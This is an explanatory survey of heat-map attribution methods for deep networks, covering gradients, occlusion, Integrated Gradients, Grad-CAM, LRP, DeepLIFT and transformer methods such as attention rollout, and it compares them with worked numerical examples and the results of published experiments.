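# Unified frameworks for explaining deep-network predictions with heat maps

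## What a heat map of a prediction shows, and why methods disagree

A deep network is a mathematical function built from many layers of simple calculations. A common kind, called a classifier, takes an input such as a photograph and produces a number, called a class score, for each class it covers, such as "dog" or "tennis ball". A final step called softmax usually converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the network's prediction. These numbers don't show which part of the photograph the prediction depended on, so researchers often use heat maps to try to show it.

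An attribution is a number given to one part of an input, such as a pixel, a larger image region or a word, for its share in one prediction. An attribution method computes these numbers from a model and an input. A heat map, also called a saliency map, is a picture of the attributions drawn over the image or text. Red usually marks parts that raise the score of the class in question, and blue marks parts that lower it, a convention described in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017).

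Heat maps can reveal patterns a network has learned that its accuracy doesn't show. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) studied a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and coloured each word by its effect on the prediction. The words "how many" pushed the network towards "a number", as they should, but the irrelevant name "charles" pushed it towards "yes or no".

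Heat maps can differ even when they come from the same method, because a colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), and their three attributions must be merged into one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, kept the largest of the three, ignoring sign. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the signs when they studied a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. They found that the edges of lesions counted for the diagnosis and the interiors counted against it, a difference that a map without signs could not have shown.

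Attributions also depend on which output they explain. Suppose a network starts from a probability of 0.5 and one part of the input adds 100 to the raw score, which lifts the probability to almost 1. That part receives a credit of 0.5. If a second, equally strong part is also present, the probability can barely rise further, so each part receives only 0.25, even though each still adds 100 to the raw score. For this reason, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) recommends explaining the score before softmax.

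### Baseline and completeness

A share in a prediction is always measured relative to a baseline, a reference input such as a black or blurred image. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that people make a similar comparison when they blame an event on a cause, implicitly comparing it with what would have happened without the cause. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines the baseline as an uninformative input to which the model assigns a near-zero score.

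Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to contain no signal, as well as to score near zero. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring the network's score for "elephant" to zero, but attributions computed against that photograph could reflect the altered microscope as much as the elephant. For images they use a black baseline, although they note that random noise would also qualify. For text they replace each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros, which works in practice even though it corresponds to no valid text. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting that the user must choose, and each choice makes its own assumption about what it means for part of an image to be missing.

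Once there is a baseline, one can ask whether the attributions account for the whole prediction. Completeness is the property that attributions add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline:

sum of attributions = f(x) − f(b),

where f is the network's output for the class, x the input and b the baseline. The property matters most where people use the output as a quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums: an itemised bill ought to add up to the total. But completeness only fixes the total. It leaves open how to divide it.

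A small function makes it possible to compare methods by number:

f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2²

Here x1 and x2 stand for two regions of an image, with the value 1 when a region is visible and 0 when it is black. The input is (1, 1), where f = 5, and the baseline is (0, 0), where f = 0. Region 1 alone adds 3 to f. Region 2 alone adds nothing, but it adds 2 when region 1 is also visible. This 2 is hard to attribute because it belongs to neither region alone.

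### Five ways to compute attributions

**The plain gradient.** In a linear model, the weight on each pixel is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan and colleagues approximate it near one image by a linear function whose weights are the gradient, meaning the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel:

attribution of part i = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x.

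The size of a pixel's slope shows how much a small change in that pixel affects the score. Computing the slopes is very fast because it takes a single backward pass through the network. For the running function, the slope in x1 is 3 + 2·x2² = 5 and the slope in x2 is 4·x1·x2 = 4.

The gradient can miss an input's contribution when a network's output levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, although only x could have raised the output.

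**Gradient × Input.** Shrikumar and colleagues found that maps improve substantially when one multiplies the gradient by the input itself:

attribution of part i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The product estimates how far the output would fall if the part were set to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. At (1, 1) the multiplication leaves the slopes unchanged, so the result is (5, 4). The estimate for region 1 is exact because f is linear in x1. The estimate for region 2 is twice the true fall because the slope in x2 shrinks as x2 does. The two attributions add up to 9, well above the output of 5. A part whose slope is zero still has an attribution of zero.

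**Occlusion.** The most direct approach is to cover part of the image and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". As a formula:

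attribution of part i = f(x) − f(x with part i set to its baseline value).

Blacking out region 1 takes the output from 5 to 0, and blacking out region 2 takes it from 5 to 3, so the attributions are (5, 2). They add up to 7 rather than 5 because removing either region also removes their joint effect of 2, so occlusion counts it twice. Occlusion is also slow, because it runs the network once for every position of the patch. Ancona and colleagues show that its results depend heavily on patch size. In their example, the map centred on the main subject only when the patches were large.

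**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues designed this method to avoid the problem of flat regions while keeping the gradient as its ingredient. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, measures the slope at every point along the way and averages:

attribution of part i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α·(x − b)) dα.

For images with a black baseline, this means fading the whole picture in from black. In the running example, both regions have the value α at each moment of the fade. The slope in x1 is 3 + 2α², which averages 3.67, and the slope in x2 is 4α², which averages 1.33. The attributions (3.67, 1.33) add up to 5. Sundararajan and colleagues prove completeness for any network whose output is continuous and has a well-defined slope almost everywhere.

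In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum, and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%. The running function is consistent with this, with a total of 5.15 after 20 steps and 5.03 after 100. A single step, taken at the input itself, gives Gradient × Input.

The baseline greatly affects the attributions. If it is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), region 1 is visible from the start and only region 2 fades in. The attributions become (0, 2), which are still complete because the output at the new baseline is 3. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through a similar case under the heading "disagreement without error", since only the baseline changes while the model and prediction stay the same.

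**Grad-CAM.** The last of the five works inside the network. It applies to convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer and compute one weight for each, the average slope of the class score over all Z cells of the grid:

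wₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j).

They then add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

heat map = max(0, Σₖ wₖ·Aₖ).

In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. They report that their maps closely resemble occlusion maps but take a small fraction of the computation. Because the grid is coarse, a Grad-CAM map can locate a cat, but not the stripes that made the network choose "tiger cat". Its values generally do not add up to the prediction, because the method drops negative values and works on an inner layer. Grad-CAM cannot be applied to the running function, which has no feature maps.

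### Different numbers, different questions

The three methods that measure a part's effect against the baseline give three different answers for the same function at the same input.

| Method | Question | Region 1 | Region 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | How far would the output fall if the present slope held all the way to zero? | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Occlusion | How far does the output fall if this region alone goes black? | 5 | 2 | 7 |
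| Integrated Gradients | How does the rise from 0 to 5 divide up if both regions fade in together? | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |

All of these numbers are correct. Someone who wants to know what happens when an object blocks region 2 needs the 2 from occlusion, and the 1.33 from Integrated Gradients would mislead them. But occlusion's numbers don't add up to the score, so they can't be used to divide it among the regions.

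Here the methods agree that region 1 matters more, but they would disagree if region 2 were twice as bright. For the input (1, 2), Gradient × Input gives (11, 16), which highlights region 2, and occlusion gives (11, 8), which highlights region 1.

The plain gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, which can differ from how much each input contributes to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which is useful to an investor deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor has put $1,000 into the first and $10 into the second, the first contributes $1,050 to the total and the second only $100. Ancona and colleagues call an attribution local if it describes the effect of tiny changes around the input, and global if it measures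 an effect relative to a baseline.

Sarpong and Commey's conclusion that disagreement between two methods resting on different choices reflects those choices and not the model seems slightly too strong. For a linear function such as 3·x1 + 2·x2, with a baseline of zero, Gradient × Input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all give the same attributions. They differ only when the function bends or its inputs interact, so a disagreement between them gives some information about the network, though it cannot establish that one of the methods is wrong.

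### What it means to unify methods

In this field, a framework is a single formula or definition from which several attribution methods follow as special cases. The general formula reproduces each method's output exactly when certain settings are fixed, either for every network or for a stated class of networks.

The methods in the table already allow a small example. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion with a zero baseline, like Integrated Gradients, is a part's value multiplied by an average slope. All three methods therefore fit one formula:

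attribution of part i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of f in xᵢ over a chosen set of points.

The methods differ in the points at which they average the slope. Gradient × Input uses only the input itself. Occlusion uses the points along which one region fades in while the other stays fully visible, and Integrated Gradients uses the points along which both fade in together. For region 2, the average slope is 4 for Gradient × Input, 2 for Occlusion and 1.33 for Integrated Gradients, as in the table.

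A formula like this describes all the methods in the same terms and shows that they differ only in the set of points they use. Other sets of points can give methods that nobody has tried. But the formula gives no reason to prefer one set over another, so a framework needs an additional requirement to choose between them. One candidate is completeness, which in the running example rules out Gradient × Input and occlusion and leaves Integrated Gradients. The framework doesn't settle whether a user should accept this requirement, and the person worried about a blocked region has no use for it.

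The distinction matters because experiments do not easily settle which method to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to formal requirements because they could think of no test that separated a method's faults from those of the model it was explaining. For example, if covering the highlighted pixels makes the score drop sharply, the pixels may have been important, or the network may never have been trained on images with covered regions.

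The frameworks in the following sections differ in how much they do beyond describing existing methods. The modified chain rule covers Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, the last two of which pass a score backwards through the network layer by layer. Later work adapts such rules to transformers and state-space models. SHAP treats several methods as linear models that imitate the network near one input, and chooses their coefficients using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Removal-based explanation classifies methods by how they remove parts of the input, which output they observe and how they summarise the effect. The local-approximation framework describes each method as fitting a simple model to the network over a particular set of altered inputs, and derives from this a rule for choosing among methods. Another framework splits the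 output into separate and joint effects of the input's parts, like the 3 and the 2 in the running function, and compares methods by how they divide these effects among the parts. GALORE combines heat maps for the predicted class, an alternative class and the network's confidence to explain why the network predicted one class rather than the other.

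## Gradient and relevance methods as one modified chain rule

Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients start from the gradients of a network's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT instead start with the output score and divide it among the units of the previous layer, repeating this until they reach the input. Ancona and colleagues proved that common versions of LRP and DeepLIFT are also gradient methods, with one substitution in the chain rule.

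The proof applies to networks whose layers alternate two steps. Each unit j first computes a weighted sum of the units i in the layer before, and then bends the result with a nonlinear function a:

zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ·xᵢ + cⱼ, then xⱼ = a(zⱼ).

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j, and cⱼ is a constant called the bias. The most common choice for a is the ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Other choices are tanh (an S-shaped curve through the origin), the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1), and softplus (a smoothed ReLU).

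### Two rules for passing a score backwards

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, gave every unit a number called its relevance, R. The output under study starts with a relevance equal to its own score, and all other outputs start with zero. Each unit then passes its relevance down in proportion to what the units below contributed to its sum:

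Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ·xᵢ / zⱼ)·Rⱼ.

If zⱼ is close to zero, the fraction can become very large. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small number ε to the denominator when zⱼ is positive and subtract it when zⱼ is negative. This version is called ε-LRP. The bias is also assigned a share, cⱼ/zⱼ, which never reaches the input, so the attributions need not add up to the score.

DeepLIFT runs the network twice, once on the input and once on the baseline, and divides up the difference between the two outputs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe several versions. With the one they call Rescale, the propagation rule is

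Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ·(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) / (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ))·Rⱼ,

where a bar marks the value a unit takes when the network receives the baseline. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels out and takes no share.

A small network shows how ε-LRP and DeepLIFT differ. It has one hidden unit, z = 2·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1, followed by a ReLU, and its output is three times the ReLU's value. At the input (1, 2), the two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to z and the bias contributes −1, so z = 2 and the output is 6. With a negligible ε, ε-LRP multiplies the output by 2/2 for the first input and 1/2 for the second, giving attributions of (6, 3), with the remaining −3 assigned to the bias. With a baseline of (0, 0) for DeepLIFT, z rises from −1 to 2, a difference of 3. The inputs account for 2/3 and 1/3 of that difference, so their attributions are (4, 2), which add up to the output of 6.

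### Replacing the slope of each nonlinearity

The ordinary chain rule finds the slope of the output with respect to an input by following every path between them. Along each path it multiplies all the weights and all the slopes a′(z) of the nonlinearities, and then it adds up the results. Ancona and colleagues keep this procedure but put another function, g(z), in place of a′(z):

modified slope = Σ over paths (product of weights × product of g(z)).

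To see that ε-LRP has this form, suppose that the relevance of each unit j in some layer equals xⱼ·Gⱼ, where Gⱼ is the modified slope of the output with respect to that unit. This is true at the output itself, where the relevance is the score and G is 1. Putting it into the LRP rule, with ε small enough to ignore, gives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ·xᵢ / zⱼ)·xⱼ·Gⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·(a(zⱼ)/zⱼ)·Gⱼ,

because xⱼ is a(zⱼ). The sum on the right is one step of the chain rule, with a(z)/z where the slope a′(z) would normally stand. The relevance of unit i is therefore xᵢ·Gᵢ, and the same argument carries down layer by layer to the input.

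DeepLIFT works the same way, except that the relevance of unit j is now (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)·Gⱼ. The rule then gives

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·[(a(zⱼ) − a(z̄ⱼ)) / (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)]·Gⱼ.

The term in square brackets is the change in the nonlinearity's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline to the actual input. Shrikumar and colleagues had already called such ratios multipliers and shown that they obey their own chain rule, so this half of the proof mostly consists of matching their terms to the modified gradient.

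In the tiny network, the hidden unit's ratio for ε-LRP is 2/2 = 1. The modified slopes are 6 and 1.5, and multiplying them by the inputs 1 and 2 gives the attributions (6, 3) again. For DeepLIFT, the ratio is (2 − 0)/(2 − (−1)) = 2/3, so the modified slopes are 4 and 1 and the attributions are (4, 2).

| Method | Factor for part i | In place of each nonlinearity's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | xᵢ | a′(z), unchanged |
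| ε-LRP | xᵢ | a(z)/z |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | xᵢ − bᵢ | (a(z) − a(z̄))/(z − z̄) |
| Integrated Gradients | xᵢ − bᵢ | a′(z), with the whole slope averaged from baseline to input |

This form also makes the methods easier to program. Standard software computes gradients automatically, so a programmer only has to override the derivative of each nonlinearity. Ancona and colleagues did this for ε-LRP in five lines of code. The documentation for *DeepLift* in Captum, a PyTorch library, cites their formulation as a basis for its implementation, which supports only the Rescale rule.

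### When the methods coincide

In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP gives the same attributions as Gradient × Input, because a ReLU's ratio a(z)/z equals its slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016, in the first description of DeepLIFT.

When a network has biases, the equality holds only if LRP's denominator includes them. Sarpong and Commey list the equality only for ReLU networks without biases, which is a narrower condition than Ancona and colleagues'. Their restriction is necessary if the denominator omits the bias. In the tiny network, leaving the −1 out of the denominator would divide the score 2 to 1 and give (4, 2) instead of (6, 3).

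The equality also holds only if ε is negligible, as *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) points out. With ε = 0.1, a ReLU unit with z = 0.01 passes on 9% (0.01/0.11) of the signal it would pass without ε, while a unit with z = 10 passes on 99%. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 and reports that the maps still resemble Gradient × Input but spread relevance more smoothly.

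Researchers disagree about whether this damping is useful. *Faster ISNet* treats it as a way to remove noise, a known problem of Gradient × Input in deep networks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) treats ε as a somewhat arbitrary number that may add noise or weaken the signal. It recommends computing Gradient × Input in linear layers because it has no fraction to stabilise. If *Faster ISNet* is right, ε is part of the method, and anyone publishing a map should report its value.

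LRP is equivalent to Gradient × Input only under one rule and in one kind of network. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes other rules, such as the α-β rule, which weights positive and negative contributions separately, and the γ rule, which favours positive ones.

ε-LRP and DeepLIFT agree when the baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and the activation function a satisfies a(0) = 0, as ReLU and tanh do. An all-zero input then leaves every unit at zero, so z̄ and a(z̄) are zero and DeepLIFT's ratio reduces to a(z)/z.

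In a ReLU network without biases, all four methods in the table give the same attributions when the baseline is zero. Integrated Gradients matches the other three because scaling the whole input up from zero scales every unit by the same factor. No ReLU switches on or off, so the gradient is constant along the path and averaging it has no effect.

Most networks have biases, and then the choice of method matters. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) give the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10. When x is just below 10, the output and the Gradient × Input attribution are both zero. When x is just above 10, the output is still almost zero, but Gradient × Input assigns just over 10 to x and −10 to the bias. ε-LRP equals Gradient × Input here, so its attribution makes the same jump. DeepLIFT's attribution instead rises smoothly with the output.

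Another of their examples is a network whose output saturates, which can be written as y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the ReLU is off, so the gradient is zero and both Gradient × Input and ε-LRP give (0, 0). Occlusion also gives (0, 0), because either input alone keeps the output at 1. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's ratio for the ReLU is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5, so each input gets 0.5.

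Their experiments suggest that how often this matters depends on the data. On handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients did about as well as Gradient × Input, so they inferred that saturation and thresholds rarely cause trouble there. On simulated DNA sequences, Gradient × Input could give too much weight to weak matches of the patterns the network had learned to detect, which they attributed to the threshold problem.

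DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both average slopes between the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network, while DeepLIFT averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately and multiplies the averages. With a single layer of nonlinearities and a linear output, the two methods give the same result, because each z changes at a constant rate as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. The tiny network has this form, so Integrated Gradients also gives it (4, 2). In deeper networks, the product of the averages generally differs from the average of the products, so DeepLIFT only approximates Integrated Gradients, but it needs far fewer passes through the network.

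Even when the two methods agree, their attributions can be misleading. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two inputs, written as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (5, 2) with a zero baseline, both methods give (0, 2), although the output depends on both inputs being present. RevealCancel, Shrikumar and colleagues' alternative to Rescale, tracks positive and negative contributions separately and gives (1, 1). Ancona and colleagues leave RevealCancel out of their framework.

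### Why ε-LRP fails with a sigmoid

For ReLU and tanh, a(z)/z is the average slope of the nonlinearity between 0 and z, because both curves pass through the origin. This is not true of the sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at z = 0. At z = 0.01 its value is 0.5025, so the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. At z = −0.01 the ratio is about −50, so the attribution passing through that unit changes sign, although the sigmoid rises everywhere. Softplus has the same problem, with a ratio of about 70 at z = 0.01.

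Only ε keeps the ratio from growing without limit as z approaches zero. Raising ε to 0.1 lowers the ratio at z = 0.01 to about 4.6, which is still 18 times the slope. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it subtracts the value at the baseline. If z̄ = 0, its ratio is (0.5025 − 0.5)/0.01 = 0.25.

Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP maps for sigmoid and softplus networks put most of the attribution on a few pixels, and they suggest that these large ratios are the cause. Bach and colleagues had recommended the rule for tanh and ReLU in particular, noting that both are zero at zero, and had warned that relevance could grow without bound when z is small. The failure therefore occurred outside the conditions for which Bach and colleagues proposed ε-LRP.

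### Products inside the network

The modified chain rule changes only nonlinearities that take a single input. Some networks also multiply units together. An LSTM, for example, is a network for sequences such as text that uses products as "gates" to control how much information it keeps. Ancona and colleagues show the difficulty with a small function:

h(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2).

At (2, 3) the two factors are 1 and 3, so h = 3. At the baseline (0, 0), h = 0, and complete attributions should add up to 3. DeepLIFT computes them in three steps:

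1. The first ReLU goes from z̄ = −1 to z = 1, so its ratio is (1 − 0)/(1 − (−1)) = 0.5. The second goes from 0 to 3, with a ratio of 1.
2. The product keeps its ordinary slopes. The slope with respect to each factor is the value of the other, which gives 3 for the first and 1 for the second.
3. The attributions are 2 · 0.5 · 3 = 3 for x1 and 3 · 1 · 1 = 3 for x2.

They add up to 6, which is twice the output. Each factor's slope is computed with the other factor already at its full value, so DeepLIFT counts their joint effect twice.

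Integrated Gradients follows the points (2α, 3α) from α = 0 to 1. The first factor and both slopes are zero until α reaches 0.5. After that, the slope in x1 is 3α and the slope in x2 is 2α − 1. Their averages over the whole path are 1.125 and 0.25, which gives attributions of 2 · 1.125 = 2.25 and 3 · 0.25 = 0.75, for a total of 3.

The running function, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2², also contains a product. If the squaring counts as a nonlinearity and the product keeps its ordinary slopes, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP both replace the square's slope of 2 at x2 = 1 with 1/1 = 1. Both then give (5, 2), the same as occlusion, which sums to 7 instead of 5. The first version of DeepLIFT had a separate rule for products that kept the sum correct, but Ancona and colleagues' form omits it.

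### Local and global attribution

Every method in the table multiplies a slope by the input or by the input's difference from the baseline. People had often justified this factor by the sharper maps it produces, but Ancona and colleagues note that some of that sharpness may come from the original image. They argue that the factor's real purpose is to turn a local attribution into a global one. In their investment example, it turns each investment's return per dollar into its contribution to the final capital.

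Local attributions suit questions about how to change the output. For example, an attacker who wants to flip a prediction with the smallest possible change to an image needs to know where the slopes are steepest. Global attributions suit questions about what produced the present score. However, the factor also gives any part that equals its baseline an attribution of zero in all four methods, so with a black baseline a black pixel gets no credit, even if the network relies on it.

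### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues also compared the methods by experiment. They began with a network that recognises handwritten digits and an image of the digit 0, and set the image's pixels to zero one at a time, starting with those with the highest attributions. The pixels chosen by occlusion changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, those chosen by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion better describes each pixel on its own, while Integrated Gradients better captures the effect of many pixels together.

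To test this idea systematically, they defined a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set of n parts of the input,

sum of the attributions in the set = f(x) − f(x with the whole set at zero).

Sensitivity-n is completeness with a zero baseline when n is the total number of parts, and it is the definition of occlusion when n = 1. A method generally cannot satisfy it for every n. For the running function, the attributions must be occlusion's (5, 2) when n = 1, which sum to 7, but they must sum to 5 when n = 2. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare satisfy Sensitivity-n for all n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case the methods all give the same attributions.

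Since no method can pass in full, they measured how close each one comes. For each input and each value of n, they drew 100 random sets of n parts and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual change in the output. They varied n from 1 to about 80% of the parts and averaged over about a thousand inputs from each dataset.

| Dataset | Networks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
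| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One fully connected and one convolutional design, each with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus | 97.9–99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Convolutional, ReLU | 80.5% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Inception V3, a large convolutional network | 95.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Shallow fully connected network; LSTM | 87.3% for both |

Occlusion was the best method for small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave very similar results except on the LSTM, where DeepLIFT failed, as the counterexample with a product would suggest. ε-LRP matched Gradient × Input in the ReLU networks and failed with sigmoid and softplus. In the shallow network for film reviews, all methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n, apparently because each word's effect was nearly independent of the other words.

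The results were weakest on Inception V3, the largest network, where all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the score and produced noisy maps. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion for finding the few most important parts, although it takes more computation, and Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT for effects that involve many parts at once.

These experiments support the theory well, but they are a limited guide to choosing a method. Correlation does not depend on scale, so a method whose attributions were all twice the correct size would get the same correlation, even though it would violate Sensitivity-n. The test also depends on the value that replaces a removed pixel. Ancona and colleagues scaled the images from −1 to 1, so on MNIST a pixel set to zero is mid-grey, halfway between the background and the stroke. A different replacement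 could change both the attributions and the score they are compared with.

Similar measurements are still in use. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes fidelity, a popular metric that is also the correlation between summed attributions and the change in output when sets of parts are replaced with their baseline values. Sensitivity-max, despite its name, is a different metric that measures how much the attributions themselves change when the input changes slightly, as *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) explains.

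## Extending the rules to transformers and state-space models

The propagation rules of LRP and DeepLIFT suit convolutional networks, which mostly compute weighted sums and apply single-input nonlinearities. Transformers also multiply and divide quantities that the network has computed from the input, and the rules handle these steps badly.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments in a text and small square patches in an image. It represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and updates the embeddings layer by layer. In the step called attention, each token j receives a weighted average of information from all tokens:

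yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ·vᵢ.

Here vᵢ is the "value" computed from token i, and pᵢⱼ is the attention weight, which sets how much vᵢ contributes to the output for token j. To compute the weights, the network compares a "query" from token j with a "key" from each token i, and softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The values and the weights are both computed from the tokens, so both factors in the formula depend on the input. Most layers run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

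### Products and normalisation

Products cause the same double counting as in the earlier DeepLIFT example. Let h = a·b with a = 2 and b = 3, so h = 6. The slope in a is 3 and the slope in b is 2, so Gradient × Input gives 6 to each factor, for a total of 12, which is twice the output.

One repair splits the output equally and gives (3, 3). It assumes that both factors deserve the same credit because the product would be zero if either were zero. Another repair treats a as a constant, like a fixed weight, and gives (0, 6). It assumes that a only controls how much of b gets through, and that b contains the evidence.

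The relevances add up to 6 under both repairs, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. We have the same problem with the running function, f = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2² at (1, 1), where ε-LRP and DeepLIFT gave (5, 2) for an output of 5. If the square passes on its relevance unchanged, splitting the product equally gives (4, 1), and treating x1 as a constant within the product gives (3, 2).

Layer normalisation causes the opposite error. It subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

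yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numbers (3, 1) become (1, −1), and so do (6, 2). Scaling the input up or down changes almost nothing, so the Gradient × Input attributions below this layer add up to almost zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that only a fraction ε/(variance + ε) of the total gets through. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, that is about a millionth.

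### Attention rollout

A simpler approach ignores gradients and draws the attention weights as a heat map. This works poorly in the upper layers because each embedding there already mixes information from many tokens, so a large weight on the fifth position doesn't mean that the fifth word mattered.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace the weights back to the input with a method called attention rollout. For each layer they average the attention matrix W over the heads and mix it with the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then multiply the results for all L layers:

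A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I, and rollout = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁.

The identity matrix stands for the residual connection, which adds each token's old embedding to its new one. Suppose that in both layers of a small network, token 1 gives 60% of its attention to itself and 40% to token 2, while token 2 attends only to itself. Averaging the attention matrix with the identity changes token 1's weights to 80% and 20%. After two layers, token 1 draws 64% from itself (0.8 · 0.8) and 36% from token 2 (0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2).

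Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared each word's score with the change in the prediction when a placeholder replaced the word. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow, reached 0.70, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

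Rollout did much worse on DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, when the model classified the sentiment of film reviews. Its correlation with input gradients was 0.13, compared with 0.54 in the small model. The earlier good result may therefore be largely due to the small network and simple task.

Rollout also leaves out most of the network. It produces the same map for every class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, and it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Abnar and Zuidema warned that it would favour early tokens in text generators, where tokens can attend only to earlier ones. *AtMan* (2023), which measures the effect of suppressing tokens inside the attention layers, adapted rollout to such models for comparison. On a question-answering dataset, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1,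 compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method.

Researchers still use rollout, but some now make more limited claims about it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets it as a description of what attention passes between tokens, not of how the embeddings change.

### Combining attention with gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, make the map depend on the class. They multiply each attention weight by the slope of the class score with respect to that weight, set negative results to zero and average over the heads. The resulting matrix Ā updates a relevance matrix R, which starts as the identity:

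R ← R + Ā·R.

This covers self-attention, where tokens of one kind attend to each other. Models that answer questions about pictures often use cross-attention as well, which lets text tokens draw on image tokens and the reverse. Chefer and colleagues keep separate matrices for the influence of text on text, image on image, image on text and text on image. When text attends to the image, the update for the image's influence on text is

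R_ti ← R_ti + (R̄_tt)ᵀ · Ā · R̄_ii.

The first factor accounts for earlier mixing among the text tokens, and the last for earlier mixing among the image tokens. The bars mark a normalisation that gives each token's own content the same total weight as the content it has received from other tokens. A further update, R_tt ← R_tt + Ā·R_it, accounts for text information that returns to the text tokens through the image tokens. Encoder-decoder models need only three matrices, because the encoder, which reads the input, receives no information from the decoder, which produces the output.

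Chefer and colleagues tested VisualBERT, which uses only self-attention, and LXMERT, which adds cross-attention, on 10,000 questions about images. When they removed image tokens from LXMERT, starting with the least relevant, its accuracy held up well even after more than 80% were gone.

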